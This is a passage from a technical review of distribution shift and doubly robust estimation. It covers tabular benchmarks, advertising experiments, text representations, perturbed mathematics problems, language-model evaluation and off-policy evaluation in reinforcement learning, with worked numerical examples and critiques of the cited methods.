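*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers a wider range of subjects. Across its 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting students' answers at new schools. Source accuracy and the change in the outcome distribution together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy, though a change in that distribution does not by itself establish label shift. Methods designed for such changes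 did not remove their link to the drop in accuracy. Gardner and colleagues write that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three types of shift.

Liu et al. and Zeng et al. both expect less conditional shift in images. People often label an image by looking at it, so the image contains most of the information that determines the label, and careful labellers elsewhere should choose the same label. Liu et al. make a similar argument about text. The census data on income, by contrast, have only nine variables per person, which leave out much that affects earnings.

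The argument depends on where the labels come from. It applies to photos that people sort into cats and dogs, but less well to a scan labelled from a biopsy, because the image may not show everything that affects the biopsy result. It also fails if labelling standards differ, as they may have in the chest X-ray collections from Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana. Neither group measured conditional shift in images with the method it used for tables, so the contrast between images and tables rests more on reasoning than on a direct comparison.

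### Adjusted estimates against randomised trials

Randomised trials provide a stricter test of adjustment, because random assignment removes systematic differences in both measured and unmeasured variables. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. Many tracked several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gave 1,673 results in total. In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the ads, or a control group, which could not.

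The researchers then set the control group aside to imitate an advertiser running an ordinary campaign. They compared users in the test group who saw an ad with those who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 variables with double machine learning, the cross-fitted doubly robust method described earlier. The unexposed users are the source, the exposed users are the target, and Y is what a user would have done without the ad. Deep networks modeled the outcome and estimated the chance of exposure, which determines the weights.

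The table compares estimates of lift, the percentage by which ads raised an outcome among the users who saw them. The last column is the median distance between the two estimates for the same trial.

| Type of outcome | Median lift in the trials | Median lift from double machine learning | Median error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 115 |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 103 |
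| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 57 |

The double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's in 75% of the 1,673 comparisons. But it was closer to the trial's than the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users was in about four-fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. An older method, which compares users with similar estimated chances of exposure, gave even higher median lifts of 173%, 176% and 64%.

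The errors look so large partly because the effects are small. Suppose 1.00% of exposed users would have bought without the ad and 1.05% bought with it, a true lift of 5%. If the analyst predicts that 0.85% would have bought without the ad, the estimated lift is 1.05/0.85 − 1, or about 24%. The prediction is off by only 0.15 percentage points, which might not matter to someone forecasting sales, but it makes the ad look nearly five times as effective as it is.

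Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An auction uses bids and constantly updated predictions about a user to decide which ad the user sees. Advertising platforms typically do not store all of this information for later analysis, so even 5,000 recorded variables can omit some of the reasons one user saw an ad and another did not.

This makes omitted variables a plausible main cause, but Gordon and colleagues could not add the missing auction data to confirm this. The errors also tended to be larger in campaigns that reached a larger share of the test group, which left fewer unexposed users for comparison. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw at least one ad. Weak overlap or an inaccurate outcome model could therefore explain some of the error.

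### Other causes of conditional shift

An omitted variable can explain why a study finds a change in the distribution of Y given X, but so can a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome. Reddy and colleagues give the example of food stamp rules, which differ between American states. Rules for public health insurance also vary by state, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy between Nebraska and Louisiana.

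Reweighting would not work even if an analyst treated a state's rules as an omitted variable and added them to the data. No household in the source state lives under the target state's rules, so overlap would fail and the long weights would be infinite. Severity of illness is different, because hospital P has some severely ill patients and the auditors could give them more weight. The taxi data may involve both kinds of change. New York has some hours of very heavy traffic, which an analyst could use to represent a more congested city, but it has no rides on Bogotá's roads.

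Annotation shift, the difference in labelling between sites described earlier, can look the same in the data. Having radiologists from both hospitals label the same scans would reveal it, but collecting more patient variables would not.

Poor overlap is a more basic problem because conditional shift is undefined for inputs that occur in only one of the populations. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proves that the usual measures of conditional shift can take arbitrary values when such inputs exist. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using a shared population to compare outcomes only where the inputs overlap, but this comparison gives no information about the rest of the target population.

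*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers a measure of conditional shift that is defined even when the source and target data don't overlap. It pairs source cases with target cases, mostly ones with similar inputs, using a calculation like the one used for the Wasserstein distance, and averages the distance between the outcome distributions in each pair. In a test on about 9,000 enzyme mutations from 180 families, the measure was large between families. The paper gives this shift as the reason models failed to predict the stability of enzymes in new families.

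This measure can be large even when no variable is missing and the relationship between X and Y has not changed. Suppose Y equals X in both populations, with source inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 2 and 3. The paired cases are 2 apart on average, so the measured conditional shift is 2.

Random variation in the outcome can also inflate the estimate. If Y is a fair coin toss in both populations, there is no conditional shift, but the outcomes differ in half of the pairs, so the estimate is 0.5. The paper proves that this excess is at most the sum of the root-mean-square errors of the best possible predictions in the two populations. The excess is therefore small when X nearly determines Y, but it can be large when important variables are missing from X, even if those variables have the same distribution in both populations.

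### Adding variables and checking the result

More direct evidence comes from measuring a suspected variable and checking whether the conditional shift shrinks. Liu and colleagues did this for the income model they trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each population and found that the people on whom the two models disagreed most were largely graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census.

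| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original variables | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

The new variable removed four-fifths of the drop, mostly by reducing the conditional shift. It raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so omitting it would have seemed harmless in a test on source data alone. The omission lowered accuracy in Puerto Rico because English proficiency differs greatly between the two places.

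Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and say that English proficiency may be one cause of the shift. They chose the variable after seeing outcomes from Puerto Rico, which an analyst usually would not have. Low proficiency may also be partly a proxy for other features of Puerto Rico's economy. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for the shift from California to South Dakota.

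Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden causes across tabular benchmarks without naming particular variables. They measured how much information the place gives about the outcome once the inputs are known, and about the inputs once the outcome is known. The first quantity is zero under covariate shift and the second is zero under label shift, while a shift in a hidden cause of both the inputs and the outcome can make both positive. They concluded that hidden confounding is common in these datasets. But a change in eligibility rules can also make both quantities positive. If one state is more generous, the same household is more likely to receive food stamps there, and the recipients include richer households. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence against pure covariate shift and pure label shift than they are for hidden causes.

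Hidden causes would also explain a result by Nastl and Hardt. On 16 tabular datasets, they found that models using every available variable were more accurate, on both source and target, than models using only variables that cause the outcome. Many researchers had expected the models limited to causes to transfer best, since causal relationships should be more stable than other associations. Reddy and colleagues argue that the extra variables act as proxies, carrying information about a hidden cause even if they don't affect the outcome themselves.

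For example, suppose the auditors don't know how ill each patient was, but do know who later moved to intensive care. The move cannot have caused the scan reader's errors. If, at both hospitals, 80% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others moved, adjusting for scanner type and intensive care would give an estimated error rate of 37.7% at Q. Intensive care is an imperfect proxy for severity, but including it removes about half of the bias that remains after adjusting for scanner type alone.

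Extra variables can also help by making predictions more accurate everywhere, and Nastl and Hardt's models improved on the source as well as the target. Their result is therefore consistent with Reddy and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it. A proxy can also make estimates worse if its relationship to the hidden cause changes. If hospital Q had more intensive care beds and admitted milder cases to them, the auditors would overestimate how many of its patients were severely ill.

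## What is omitted when a language model reads the text?

A language model can lose some of the information needed to label a text, even when a careful reader could label it from the text alone. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of omission. Some facts, such as who wrote or labelled the text, are outside it. Other information is in the text but missing from the model's representation, the list of numbers that stands for the text in later calculations.

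Suppose a firm wants to detect complaints among its customers' messages, and one customer writes "Great, another delay". A program that only counts positive and negative words misses the sarcasm, though a better representation might capture it. No representation of the message could show that the customer's last three orders were also late. Either the sarcasm or the order history can act as an omitted variable U. If sarcasm is more common in the target than in the source among messages with the same representation, omitting it biases the weights and the outcome model, just as omitting severity did in the hospital audit.

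### Richer representations and overlap

Keeping more of the text reduces the second kind of omission but makes overlap worse. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe this trade-off using the two parts of the scale S in the bias formula. The short outcome model's average squared error, σ², usually falls as the representation keeps more information. The average squared short weight, ν², rises because more detail makes it easier to tell the two groups of texts apart. If the representation is the exact wording, hardly any target text also appears in the source.

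They tested this by estimating how one feature of a text affects its readers, adjusting for the rest of the text. In Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, they adjusted for between two and nine other word categories. As they added categories, σ² fell, ν² rose and the estimates moved closer to the true effect. Overlap was good in these data, so the benefit of the extra information outweighed the rise in ν².

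A second test used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, and treated a clinical trial's result as the true effect. A high-dimensional representation from a model called MPNet had a much larger ν² than any other. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved overlap, left σ² about the same and brought the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But the confidence interval for every representation's estimate included both the trial's result and zero, so the test can't establish which representation was best.

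### A worst-case score

The 2026 paper applies the bias formula to a model's loss ℓ on the target. Write h(X) for the representation of a text X. The short outcome model $g_s$ predicts the loss from h(X), and the short weight $w_s$ is the density ratio of h(X). The doubly robust estimate of the target loss is then

$$L_s = E_Q[g_s(h(X))] + E_P[\,w_s(h(X))\,(\ell - g_s(h(X)))\,].$$

This equals the target loss if texts with the same representation have the same average loss in both populations. To allow for omitted variables, Lin and colleagues add the largest bias possible for an assumed strength:

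$$\text{worst-case loss} = L_s + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

For the scan reader, σ is 0.419 and ν is 1.166. A strength $\rho C_Y C_D$ of 0.1 raises the estimated error rate from 31.6% to 36.5%, and a strength of 0.254 raises it to the true 44%.

The paper writes the worst-case loss with the long doubly robust loss in place of $L_s$. An analyst can't compute the long loss, because it requires U. Using it would also count the bias twice, giving 56.4% for the scan reader. Chernozhukov and colleagues centre their bounds on the short estimate.

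The definition of ρ contains a similar slip. In the bias formula, ρ is the correlation between the two errors, but Lin and colleagues define it as the squared correlation and then square it again in the squared bound. If the correlation were 0.5, their definition would give ρ = 0.25 and a bound half as large as the actual bias. This makes no difference when an analyst chooses the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ as a single number, but it would matter to anyone who computed ρ from data.

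### Perturbed mathematics problems

The main evaluation uses MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems, as the source. The targets are two sets of altered MATH problems from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The original method still solves the problems in the simple set, but a small change to the wording makes it fail in the hard set. For example, one original problem asks for the chance that three presenters chosen from a round table were sitting together, which is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second presenter to have sat between the first and third, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12.

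The table gives accuracy on the 279 original problems and their altered versions for four of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues evaluated GPT-4.1, which they expected to have been trained on MATH but not on the altered problems. They estimated its target performance using weights and outcome models based on six representations, ranging from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. The doubly robust estimates were too high on both sets, and more so on the hard set. As they raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case score fell to the observed score.

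The altered problems suggest why a representation might not capture the change. Huang and colleagues used each hard problem to search for its original among all 279, ranking them by how similar their representations were to the hard problem's, and the original nearly always came first. The alteration that defeats the original method therefore changes a problem's representation little compared with the differences between problems. This search used a different representation from the six in the evaluation.

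Some of the optimism may have a simpler cause, a difference in problem difficulty. Huang and colleagues altered only level-5 problems, the hardest of MATH's five levels. If Lin and colleagues used all of MATH as the source, the targets also contained a larger share of difficult problems. MATH records the level of every problem, so an analyst could weight on it.

### What the crossing point measures

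Raising the assumed strength until the bound meets the observed score is the same as dividing the gap between the observed loss and $L_s$ by σν. With unlimited data and perfectly fitted models, the quotient is exactly $\rho C_Y C_D$, but it doesn't separate the three factors. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the quotient is the smallest value that $C_Y C_D$ could have, although Lin and colleagues call it an upper bound on the factors. For the scan reader, the quotient is 0.254 and the actual $C_Y C_D$ is 0.256.

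In practice the gap also includes fitting error. Suppose the hospital auditors had fitted both models so badly that every weight was 1 and every predicted error rate was 25%. Their estimate would be 25%, the gap would be 19 points, and the quotient would be 0.19/0.433, or 0.44. They would attribute the whole gap to omitted variables, although 6.6 of the 19 points came from scanner type, which they had recorded. The gap also includes sampling error, since an accuracy near 70% on 279 target problems has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

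This complicates the comparison of representations. On the hard set, GPT-4.1's representation gave the narrowest range of strengths and the lowest upper end. Its estimated ν² was also much larger than the others', most of which were close to 1, the value for two sets that look identical. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's representation captured a difference in the problems' logic that the others did not. But the quotient has ν in its denominator, so a larger estimate of ν² makes it smaller. With a gap of 10 points and σ = 0.4, the quotient is 0.25 when ν² is 1 and 0.125 when ν² is 4. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the analyst estimated ν².

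The estimation method makes ν² too low when the weights fit badly. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate it, in the case of a target average, as $2E_Q[\hat w] - E_P[\hat w^2]$, where $\hat w$ is the fitted weight. The weighting identity turns this into

$$E_P[w_s^2] - E_P[(\hat w - w_s)^2].$$

A value near 1 can mean that the representation does not capture the difference between the two sets, or that the fitted weights do not reflect it. The weights are hard to fit with so few target problems.

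The same expression explains how the estimate of ν², a squared quantity, can be negative, as it was for Empath, a word list that sorts words into topics. The estimate is negative when the fitted weights have a larger mean squared error than weights of zero would. For the scan reader, fitted weights of 0.2 and 4 in place of the true 0.4 and 1.6 would give −1.54, although the true ν² is 1.36. Lin and colleagues suggest that Empath's large negative value may reflect a severe lack of overlap, and they link it to Empath's very wide range of strengths. In their earlier paper, they attributed small negative values to noise. Whatever the cause, the bound requires ν, and a negative estimate of ν² has no real square root, so Empath's range is little evidence of what its representation omits.

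### When one set was in the training data

The evaluation also has an issue with overlap, which the bias formula requires along with covariate shift. Let U record whether GPT-4.1 saw a problem during training. Suppose it saw all of MATH and none of the altered problems, and that this affects its answers. U is then "seen" for every source case and "unseen" for every target case. Covariate shift requires U among the long variables, but including it makes the long weights infinite, as with the states' food stamp rules. Leaving U out restores overlap but violates covariate shift.

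The calculation does not show this, because some finite strength will always close a finite gap. The result is still a standardised measure of how far the estimate missed, but it isn't the strength of a variable that reweighting could have corrected for.

Familiarity may be a matter of degree, so some source problems could be nearly as unfamiliar as the altered ones. Training a model on only part of MATH would also leave some source problems unseen. Huang and colleagues drew 164 of their original problems from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45% of the training problems and 24% of the test problems, which is consistent with more exposure to the training split. There was no such difference for o1-mini, which solved 94% and 95% respectively.

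### Training for the worst case

Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. In the first experiment, the source was Amazon reviews of musical instruments and the target was reviews of office products. They generated each review's label from ten word-category features, then hid a random selection of those features from the model in each of 100 runs. Because they knew which features were hidden, they could calculate the true strength of the omitted features. The stronger these features were, the more worst-case training improved on doubly robust training.

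The other two experiments used real labels and 11 assumed strengths, with zero being ordinary doubly robust training. One used EmoBank, a set of sentences that annotators rated from negative to positive on a five-point scale. The source was sentences that their writers meant to be positive, and the target was sentences meant to be negative. The gain in target performance peaked at a strength of about 0.8. The other experiment, on hate speech, used Reddit comments as the source and comments from the social network Gab as the target, and the gain peaked at about 0.06. In both experiments, performance declined at higher strengths because training was too pessimistic.

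Lin and colleagues infer that the EmoBank representation omits strong variables and the hate speech representation omits weaker ones. They used target labels to find the peaks, though, and an analyst without those labels would have to choose the strength by benchmarking. EmoBank also has an overlap problem. The experiment split the data on the writer's intention, which is the obvious omitted variable, so the source has no sentences that were meant to be negative.

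The form of the training objective may have contributed to the EmoBank result. Predicting the loss is awkward during training, because the loss changes whenever the model does. For common losses, Lin and colleagues rearrange the objective so that g predicts the label instead. With squared error and a prediction f,

$$(Y-f)^2 = f^2 - 2fY + Y^2,$$

and they drop the last term because it doesn't depend on f. This is harmless in ordinary training. In worst-case training it isn't, because the average of Y² depends on which target distribution is the worst.

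Suppose a model can only predict one positive number c for every sentence, the weights are all 1, the average source rating is 3.4 and σ is 0.5. If the target average could be higher or lower than 3.4 by the same amount, the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error is 3.4. Without the Y² term, and with k for the assumed strength, the objective becomes

$$c^2 - 2c\,(3.4 - 0.5k),$$

which is smallest at c = 3.4 − 0.5k. With k = 0.8, the model predicts 3.0. This improves the prediction if the target's ratings are lower than the source's, as one would expect in EmoBank, and makes it worse if they are higher. A peak near zero could then mean that little was missing, or that the shift went the other way.

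The training experiments probably used this version, since Lin and colleagues fitted g beforehand on separate data. If they also kept the ratings on their original scale, part of the EmoBank gain could come from lowering predictions. They compared their method only with doubly robust and unadjusted training. An ordinary penalty on large predictions would have been a useful third comparison.

### Learning from readers' reactions

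*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses doubly robust methods to train language models on human preferences. It starts from data in which each text has a numerical reaction from a reader. Readers usually choose what they read, which can mislead a model trained on their reactions. For example, people who use hate speech may be more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the model could learn that hateful text is good.

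Random assignment of texts to readers removes this problem, and many crowdsourced datasets have it. The source is then the distribution R of texts shown to readers, and the target is the distribution of texts that the model f would write. The average reaction to the model's texts is

$$V(f) = E_R\!\left[\frac{P_f(X)}{P_R(X)}\,(Y - g(X))\right] + E_f[g(X)].$$

Training chooses f to maximise this value. The researchers call this method doubly robust causal preference optimisation, and they call the version without g causal preference optimisation. The term that contains only g resembles standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model predicts people's reactions. Because the experimenters set the probabilities $P_R$, the weights are known in principle, and g can be wrong without causing bias. An analyst can therefore train g on a larger set of ratings from readers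 who chose their own texts.

In tests with Llama 2 7B, the doubly robust method produced less hateful comments than training on the outcome model, g, alone. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, where reactions were hard to predict, the version without g did best. The researchers then trained g on reversed ratings, so that it gave the highest scores to the texts readers had liked least. Training on g alone then did significantly worse, while the doubly robust method did slightly better than before. The researchers do not explain this improvement. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. Its agreement with human judges was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the humans agreed with one another even less, at 0.17.

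If readers see texts from a fixed collection, $P_R$ is zero for every text outside it. A language model can write almost anything, so overlap fails for most of what it might write. The experiments instead estimated $P_R$ with a language model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new texts some probability, but the weights are no longer known exactly. Random assignment also doesn't make the readers representative. If crowdworkers react differently from a product's users, both the weighted ratings and the outcome model reflect the crowdworkers' reactions rather than the users'.

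### Reweighting benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes this from the average over a stated target population, and the two averages can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A completes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, while agent B completes 80% and 50%. On a benchmark with 80% short tasks, A leads 78% to 74%. For a firm whose tasks are 40% short, B leads 62% to 54%.

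Reweighting by length gives the right answer only if the firm's long tasks are as hard as the benchmark's. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this kind of assumption explicitly for its deployment-weighted scores. Within each task profile, both the results and the auxiliary signals that help predict them must have the same distribution in deployment as in the test data.

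Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, use weighting to predict scores on new programming benchmarks without running the new tests. They convert each prompt to a representation, estimate its density in the old and new benchmarks, and weight the old scores by the clipped ratio of the two densities. Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, the predicted correctness scores were off by 1.1 percentage points on average. They argue that the prompt distribution determines a model's expected score when the model and the scoring method are fixed. That is true of the complete prompts, but the weights use a compressed representation, and a new benchmark may have stricter tests. They also suggest that a surprising score could reveal that a model had seen the benchmark in training, but a feature missing from the representation could also make a score surprising.

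When people supply the scores, their characteristics also matter. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who differ from a product's users and sometimes skip sensitive items. Its weights correct for both problems by dividing the density ratio by the probability that a rater completes the item. Its outcome model predicts human ratings with the help of a language model that imitates raters of a given age, sex or background. The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in simulations based on two sets of real conversations.

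| Method | PRISM (helpfulness) | DICES (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, which assumes no sampling bias | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a refinement of PPI++ | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 93% | 86% |

Fitting the weights directly, with a loss similar to uLSIF's, made the largest difference on DICES. The method still assumes that raters with the same recorded traits would rate the same content alike in both populations. The simulations varied the recorded traits, the content and the rate of skipped items, so they don't show how the intervals would perform if an unrecorded trait, such as political opinion, also shifted.

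Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a case where weighting failed. They compared five versions of a language model system on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. One method reweighted stored responses from one version to represent another. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was more than 80% of the actual sample size, yet the method ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time. The stored responses rarely resembled what the other versions would typically write, and stabilising the weights could not supply the missing examples.

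Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust combination of the two approaches ranked 94.1% correctly, so adding the weighted responses did not help. *OTROPE* (2026) examines the opposite weakness, a poor predictor. In one of its simulations, the responses shift but the predictor does not use them, and larger shifts require more labelled cases for a stable estimate.

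The automatic judge's score can also leave out information about quality. If the judge favours long answers, the same score means lower quality from a wordy system than from a concise one, which is a conditional shift. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect a few trusted labels for each system and test whether the judge's average error is zero. Three systems passed the test, but a fourth, designed to be unhelpful, failed because the judge overestimated its quality by 0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test could not detect errors that GPT-5 shared with the judge. The test's power also depends on the number of labels. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 labels would give a standard error of 0.03, enough to detect a bias of 0.31 easily but not one of 0.03.

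## How are importance weights and doubly robust estimators used in reinforcement learning?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one decision rule would do from data logged under another, as when an analyst reweights one chatbot's stored responses to predict another's score. It is central to reinforcement learning, the study of sequences of decisions that earn rewards, because testing a new rule directly can be slow, expensive or dangerous. At each step, a decision-maker observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and then the state changes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the horizon H is the number of steps. The analyst wants to estimate the average total reward under a new policy π from a log produced by the behaviour policy b.

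Suppose doctors gave patients either a low or a high dose of a drug each day for 20 days, choosing by coin toss, and recorded a daily health score as the reward. The new policy would give the high dose with probability 80%. The source P is the distribution of patient histories under the coin toss, and the target Q is their distribution under the new policy. If patients respond to each dose in the same way under both, the probabilities of those responses cancel in the density ratio, and only the action probabilities remain:

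$$\frac{q(\text{history})}{p(\text{history})} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The analyst can therefore calculate the weights without knowing how the drug works. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a high dose and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a low dose, the same weights as in the hospital audit.

### Three ways to weight the rewards

The whole-trajectory estimator multiplies a patient's total reward by the product of all 20 ratios. But a dose on day 15 can't affect a health score on day 3, so the later ratios only add noise to the earlier rewards. The per-decision estimator multiplies each reward by the ratios up to that day. Writing $w_{1:t}$ for the product of the first t ratios, the two estimators average the following quantities over the logged patients:

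$$w_{1:H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{1:t}\,r_t.$$

Both estimators are unbiased when the behaviour policy is known, but multiplying ratios across steps increases their variance. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that if the ratios are independent with the same distribution, the average squared weight after H steps is the one-step value raised to the power H. Here the one-step value is 1.36, so after 20 steps the average squared weight is $1.36^{20}$, or about 470, and 10,000 patients give about as much precision as 21 patients treated under the new policy.

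The weights average 1, but a patient with ten high doses and ten low ones has a weight of only 0.01. About two-thirds of the average squared weight comes from patients with at least 19 high doses, and the coin toss produces one such patient in 50,000. A log of 10,000 patients will probably contain none, so the effective sample size calculated from it will be much too large.

A third estimator avoids the product by weighting states and actions directly. Its weight is how much more common a state and action are on day t under the new policy than in the log:

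$$\mu_t(s,a) = \frac{q_t(s,a)}{p_t(s,a)}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \text{average of } \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mu_t(s_t,a_t)\,r_t.$$

This weight is the average of $w_{1:t}$ among logged patients with the same state and action on day t. Averaging over the earlier history doesn't bias the estimate if that history doesn't affect today's reward once the state and action are known.

The table compares the estimators when each daily reward is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and doses don't affect later states. The state-action weight is then that day's ratio.

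| Estimator | Variance for one patient | Standard error with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory | 9,371 | 0.97 |
| Per-decision | 1,766 | 0.42 |
| State-action | 27 | 0.05 |
| Patients treated under the new policy | 20 | 0.04 |

The state-action estimator loses its advantage over the per-decision estimator if the drug accumulates in the body, because the state then has to include the number of high doses so far. That number determines the product of the past ratios, so $\mu_t$ equals $w_{1:t}$.

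Analysts can also divide the weights by their observed average. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting per-decision version as the most practical of the pure weighting estimators. It has lower variance than the undivided version, but it has a bias that disappears as the sample grows.

### Estimating state-action weights

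Knowing the behaviour policy gives the analyst $w_t$ but not $\mu_t$, which also depends on how often each policy leads to each state. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate such weights without multiplying ratios. They consider long-running problems where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Their weight for each state-action pair is the ratio of the discounted time the new policy spends there to the pair's frequency in the log.

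The method starts from a guess, such as a weight of 1 for every logged transition. It applies these weights to the logged transitions and draws the action that the new policy would take in each next state. It then mixes the resulting state–action pairs with initial ones, in proportions γ and 1 − γ, and fits the density ratio between this mixture and the logged data. That ratio becomes the next guess. With unlimited data and no fitting error, each round multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and correct weights by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the divergence by at least 90%.

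Earlier methods search for weights that satisfy a set of balance conditions, using a second class of functions, called critics, to detect violations. Their guarantees require the critics to be rich enough to detect every relevant violation. The new method's main modelling requirement is that its class of candidate weights contains the correct weights or close approximations to them. It still needs overlap between the logged data and what the new policy would do.

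### The doubly robust recursion

Jiang and Li extend the one-step doubly robust estimator described earlier to a sequence of decisions. Their outcome model $g_t(s,a)$, which reinforcement learning researchers call a Q-function, predicts the total discounted reward from step t onwards if the decision-maker takes action a now and follows the new policy afterwards. Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives $\bar g_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,g_t(s,a)$. Starting from $V_{H+1} = 0$ and working backwards, the analyst computes

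$$V_t = \bar g_t(s_t) + w_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - g_t(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Each step is a one-step problem whose outcome is that step's reward plus the estimate of all later rewards. The average of $V_1$ over the logged histories estimates the new policy's value.

In a two-day example with γ = 1, a patient gets a low dose on day 2 and a reward of 0. The model had predicted a reward of 0.4 for a low dose and 0.6 for a high one. The average prediction under the new policy is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so $V_2$ = 0.56 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.40. On day 1 the patient gets a high dose and a reward of 1. The predicted two-day totals were 1.0 for a low dose and 1.3 for a high one, which average 1.24 under the new policy, so $V_1$ = 1.24 + 1.6 × (1 + 0.40 − 1.3) = 1.40.

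The per-decision estimator is the special case of the doubly robust estimator in which every prediction is zero. A good outcome model reduces the variance that comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of actions. If every daily reward were 1, a correct model would make the estimate exactly 20 for every patient. But the model can't predict random rewards or changes of state. In the noise example, the best prediction is always zero, so the doubly robust estimator has the same variance as the per-decision estimator, 1,766.

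Jiang and Li prove that this remaining variance is unavoidable if the state has to be the whole history and the analyst assumes nothing else about the process. In their simulations, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than weighting for all four new policies on Mountain Car, a standard task with 100 steps. On a sailing task, self-normalised weighting was as accurate as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies. On a simulator built from records of charity donations, a variant of the doubly robust estimator was the most accurate throughout. However, this variant needs an accurate model of how states change, and Jiang and Li fitted that model the same way they built the simulator.

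Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the product of ratios with the state-action weight. With γ = 1 and $\mu_0 = 1$, their estimator averages

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big\{\mu_t\,\big(r_t - g_t(s_t,a_t)\big) + \mu_{t-1}\,\bar g_t(s_t)\Big\}.$$

This doubly robust estimator is consistent if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. With cross-fitting, it reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance if both converge and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Kallus and Uehara prove that this lowest variance grows at most with the square of the horizon, whereas without a compact state, the variance of every estimator generally grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof assumes a fixed upper limit on the state-action weights. The accumulating drug example violates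 this assumption because its weights grow with the horizon, even though its state is only a count of doses.

Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead accept some bias. They extend Jiang and Li's estimator and blend it with predictions from a model alone, which help most when the ratios are extreme. They report that the mean squared error of their estimates is often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

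### What the log has to contain

Weighting by action probabilities requires the log to include everything that influenced both the behaviour policy's choices and the later rewards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the behaviour policy's action probability plays the same role as the probability of treatment in causal inference. Interpreting the estimate causally therefore requires the same assumptions at every step. For example, if doctors chose treatments partly because of a symptom that nobody recorded, the calculated ratios could be wrong.

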